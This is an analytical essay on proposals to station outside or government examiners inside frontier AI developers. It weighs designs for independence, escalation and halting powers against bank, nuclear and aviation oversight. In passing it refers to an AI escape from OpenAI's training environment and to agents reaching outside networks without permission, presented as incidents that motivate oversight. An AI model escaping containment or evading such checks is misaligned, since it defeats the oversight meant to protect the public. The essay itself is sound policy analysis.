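Amodei wants every frontier developer to host a team from an outside organisation such as METR. These "embedded evaluators" would have much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this in September, and two months later Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with such evaluators.

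The second essay also outlines a law under which the government could block training or releases, and a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The wait would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try a voluntary wait of 14 days. That would rarely be enough time for even the most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, though 90 days might be.

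Anthropic chose to let its evaluators in, and it could presumably ask them to leave. Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likewise has each developer engage its own independent evaluator. Such evaluators are resident examiners in the full sense only if they report to a public authority.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), a secondary source, describes a board that would evaluate risks and set enforceable standards, but mentions no staff inside companies. Schatz wants Congress to act before something "horrifying" happens (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). The maximum penalty would be $250,000 per violation per day, roughly what OpenAI took in every ten minutes in 2025,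 when its revenue was about $13 billion. One violation lasting a year would cost $91 million. That is a lot more than SB 53 allows, but a company could still find it cheaper to pay the penalty for a few weeks than to delay an important model.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American proposal from November, comes closest to the usual idea of a resident examiner. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards during development. One of the proposal's precedents is the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in weapons factories.

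The framework would also give examiners a standard. Within six months, federal agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. This addresses Martino Lena's objection that extra experts would still grade a company against criteria it wrote itself. Six months looks optimistic because the Department of Energy can sort nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, but nobody has found a comparable quantity for AI models.

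The framework has two other weaknesses. It restricts examiners to national security and keeps them out of "business decisions". A release date is both a business decision and a safety decision, so companies could argue for keeping examiners out of the most important meetings. The framework also doesn't explicitly let anyone halt a training run or a release.

Hungary's proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier developers would add a permanent presence to the AI Office's existing power to evaluate models.

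| | Amodei | Schatz–Warner | November framework | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the examiners | The company, in Anthropic's voluntary version | No resident examiners described | The federal government | The EU |
| What they see | Roughly what employees see, including training | Unclear | All facilities and models | Unclear |
| To whom they report | Unclear | The board would do its own evaluations | The federal government, through an unnamed agency | Unclear |
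| Who can halt work | The government, if Congress agrees | Unclear | Nobody explicitly | Unclear, though the Commission can already restrict or recall models |

"Unclear" means the accounts above leave the point open. The number of unclear cells is a fair indication of how early these ideas are. Mills reported in October that the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on the Schatz–Warner bill.

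Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a separate Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on developers, and that it would override state AI laws. Two days after that report, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged senators to keep state laws, let the government set binding standards, and require independent examination before companies deploy models, whether internally or externally. The coalition is right about internal deployment, because an examination on release day would have come too late for every incident of the summer.

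### Whether bank examiners reduce risk

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors have long worked inside the largest banks. The best evidence that examiners change what banks do comes from 1983, when the federal regulator of savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff did not go, and the region was short of examiners for the next couple of years.

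John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche used the move as a natural experiment in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021). The lenders had not caused the shortage of examiners, so a change in their behaviour relative to lenders elsewhere probably resulted from it. They took more risks, especially in real estate, and grew faster, and more of them later failed. The 1986 fall in oil prices hurt the same states and may account for some of the failures, but it can't explain loans made before it.

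Who the examiner works for also matters. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks were more likely to fail in states where this gap was larger. The researchers attributed the state examiners' leniency partly to concern for the local economy and partly to weaker resources. They found no support for the popular theory that examiners are lenient because they hope to get jobs at the banks.

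That finding raises a concern about a national AI examiner. A federal official may be tough on a bank in Ohio because one bank matters little to the country, but the federal government regards the country's few frontier developers as national assets and could be as protective of them as a state is of its local banks.

Examiners can also see a problem and fail to get it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve's review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had noted weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022. They issued their first formal finding about them in November 2022 and planned to downgrade the bank's rating, but the bank failed before they finished.

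Barr's review blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors underestimated the bank's problems and were slow to act even on those they identified. Supervisory staff felt they needed more evidence than in the past, and a consensus, before escalating. An AI examiner who took this long would often be writing about a model its developer had already replaced.

Even a large number of examiners can miss a problem if none of them work where it starts. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office. The New York Times reported that about 110 federal examiners worked inside the bank at the time, but none in that office. Examiners at an AI company could similarly miss trouble that starts in a research cluster if they were all stationed with the team that tests finished models.

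### Nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Each site normally has at least two. They walk through the plant, watch the control room, attend meetings and read records of equipment faults. They work for the NRC and report to one of its regional offices, and they can stay at one site for up to seven years.

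NRC rules require nuclear plants to give inspectors office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Amodei's "employee-like access" is almost the same standard, and a legislature could copy much of the NRC's wording.

The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, but an individual inspector normally can't. Each plant's licence also sets operating limits that require its operators to shut down within hours if they can't correct certain faults. The NRC grades findings by colour, from green to red, and a worse grade leads to more inspections and more senior attention under a published scheme. This gives a worried inspector a defined next step, which would have helped the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank.

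The programme still nearly failed at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The resident inspectors had known about some symptoms, such as filters clogging with rust, but hadn't recognised what they meant.

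The NRC's headquarters had meanwhile drafted an order to close the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001, because similar reactors had developed cracks, but it then let the plant run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded that it did so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. So the inspectors on site lacked the expertise to interpret what they saw, and their superiors were reluctant to use their authority to act.

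Nobody has run a comparison like the Little Rock one on nuclear inspectors, so their effect on safety is harder to measure. The programme is more useful as a tested design for the job than as proof that inspectors prevent accidents.

### Boeing's in-house certifiers

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Amodei published in June, uses the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model for regulating AI. The FAA is also the best example of why a company shouldn't be allowed to choose its own examiners.

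The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. At Boeing, these engineers answered directly to the FAA until 2009, when Boeing's managers began selecting and supervising them. The engineers had excellent access and expertise, but their careers depended on the company whose work they approved.

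Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that some of the authorised engineers had known about safety-related problems and not told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

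Congress changed the arrangement that December. The FAA must now approve the people Boeing selects, and managers may not interfere with them or stop them from talking to the agency. The episode suggests that someone outside an AI company should decide the pay, promotion and dismissal of the evaluators inside it. It doesn't show that all delegation is dangerous, since air safety improved for decades under the same general approach.

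The FAA can also take measures stronger than a request but milder than a worldwide shutdown. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA sent more inspectors to Boeing's factories and capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. Amodei's waiting period is a similar limit, which an agency could lengthen or shorten depending on what the examiners found.

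### Adapting the job to AI

Independence is the easiest condition to write into law. Developers could pay a fee to the agency, as nuclear plants and national banks do, and the agency would hire the examiners. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

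Hiring experts is harder, because AI companies pay researchers far more than the government does. Congress already lets the main bank regulators set their own pay scales, and it could do the same for an agency that examines AI companies. Even so, the agency might attract mainly people at the start or end of their careers, plus some who care more about the work than the salary. Judging by METR's staff, such people exist, though perhaps not in the hundreds.

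Rotation keeps examiners from becoming too loyal to the people they see every day. In 2009 the New York branch of the Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. One employee told him that they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. If that is typical, a seven-year posting is far too long. But with only about five companies to rotate among, an examiner might move from Anthropic to OpenAI within a week, knowing most of Anthropic's research secrets. Spending several months at headquarters between postings would reduce the problem but require more staff.

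A duty to escalate should include deadlines. For example, if a developer hadn't fixed a serious finding within ten days, the examiner would have to send it to the head of the agency, who would have to order a remedy or explain in writing why none was necessary. Such deadlines would have been useful at Silicon Valley Bank, where waiting for more evidence was the easiest choice for supervisors.

Ten days is too long in an emergency, such as the escape from OpenAI's training environment in September. American mining law offers a better model for such cases. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected part of the mine, without waiting for headquarters, and the operator can challenge the order before an independent commission. An AI examiner could have a similar power to suspend a particular run for, say, 72 hours. The agency would have to justify any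 longer halt.

An examiner's power to stop a run would need clear conditions, because the examiner will face great pressure not to stop one that costs millions of dollars a day. The decision would be easier to defend if it were based on a condition such as "agents have reached an outside network without permission" rather than a general sense of alarm.

An agency also needs enough staff to keep up with its examinations. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about another federal framework, which requires CAISI to evaluate models before release but doesn't let it block them. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway. Congress could therefore weaken the examinations by cutting CAISI's budget, without changing the law.

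### Costs, secrets and China

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He means that large companies would use the rules to shut out smaller rivals, not that examiners would become too friendly with the companies they oversee. He argued that big developers can absorb the fixed costs and that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

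Sacks's argument depends on which companies have to comply. Suppose a team of 30 examiners costs $600,000 per person each year, or $18 million in total. A company with $13 billion in annual revenue earns that in about 12 hours, but the same team would cost a start-up with $50 million in revenue 36% of what it earns. Sacks would be right about a law that put examiners in both companies. The November framework covers only companies that develop the most advanced models, so the start-up would have no examiners.

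VandeHei and Allen reply instead that small models can be dangerous too, particularly those that people can download and customise. This is true, but it doesn't answer Sacks, because his point about cost becomes stronger if small models also need examiners. It would be better to apply cheaper rules to small models and reserve resident examiners for the few companies whose training runs could cause a disaster before release.

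Suspicion of Anthropic's motives is still reasonable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down, and doubts that the industry should police itself. A leader can benefit from rules that keep every company in its current position. The waiting period would partly offset that benefit if the law, like Anthropic's own version, applied only to models that advance the frontier, because the leader would wait most often while its rivals caught up. Karpf's objection is also a good reason to prefer government examiners to ones that Anthropic invites.

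Sacks told CBS News in September that safety was up to the developers and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Amodei answers that voluntary practices won't reach everyone: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." The summer's incidents support Amodei. OpenAI had safety specialists, a framework and a working alarm, and its staff still let the test continue.

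The objection about China applies mainly to the wait, since examiners can do most of their work while a company keeps working, as they do in banks. If a developer produced two new generations a year and waited 90 days each time, it would lose up to 180 days a year of help from its best model. The real loss would be smaller because the developer could keep using its previous model. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills for this purpose. His reply is plausible as long as the lead lasts, so a sensible law would let the agency shorten the wait if the lead shrank. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

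Leaks are a more practical worry. An examiner with full access is one more person a foreign intelligence service could bribe. The government has also lost sensitive data before, disclosing in 2015 that hackers had stolen the personal records of more than 21 million people from its personnel agency. Examiners could reduce the risk by working only on the company's premises and machines, and they wouldn't need copies of the model weights. American law already makes it a crime for bank examiners to reveal certain confidential information. The November framework would also have examiners check protections against theft, so they might prevent more leaks than they cause, although nobody can know this in advance.

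### Who examines the examiners

Secrecy also makes it difficult to tell whether examiners are any good. Bank supervisors keep their findings confidential, partly to avoid frightening depositors, so the public learned only after Silicon Valley Bank failed that supervisors had given it 31 warnings. Without revealing technical details, an AI agency could publish the number of serious findings at each company, how long each had been open and whether the agency had missed its own deadlines. Voters and legislators could then question the agency about its record.

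Where Congress puts the agency matters too. The Schatz–Warner board would belong to the Department of Commerce, whose main job is to help American business. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes another plan that would effectively make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model. Congress has had to separate promotion from regulation before. It split the Atomic Energy Commission, which did both for nuclear power, in 1974, and ended the FAA's legal duty to promote aviation in 1996.

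Slotkin (2026), a Democratic senator, wants a joint committee of Congress to oversee the AI industry, like the one Congress created for nuclear energy in the 1940s. A specialised committee would probably ask better questions than lawmakers do in the present hearings. But the nuclear committee became one of the industry's strongest supporters, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee would need some members from states that aren't seeking data centres.

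Making examiners independent of companies also would not protect them from the president. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners, without giving a cause. His administration later asked two AI developers to withhold models from British testers. A president who controlled the examiners could use a stop order to punish a developer for its politics, or tell examiners to ignore a friendly one. A right of appeal to a court would help a company that had been wrongly stopped, but nobody would appeal on behalf of the public if the examiners did nothing. An investigator with access to the examining agency's files could help by publishing what the agency failed to do, as the inspector general did in the report on Davis-Besse.

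Someone other than the supervising agency should investigate a serious accident. The Federal Reserve's report on Silicon Valley Bank was frank, but the Fed was partly judging itself. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently and can criticise the regulator, the FAA, as well as the manufacturer. None of the four proposals is known to include such a body for AI.

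No law yet places a resident examiner inside a frontier developer, so the closest thing to a forum is the team of evaluators at Anthropic. Anthropic invited them and lets them check whether it keeps its commitments, so obligation, information, debate and judgment are all at the company's discretion. Sanction is absent, because no one outside the company can halt its work on the basis of their findings.
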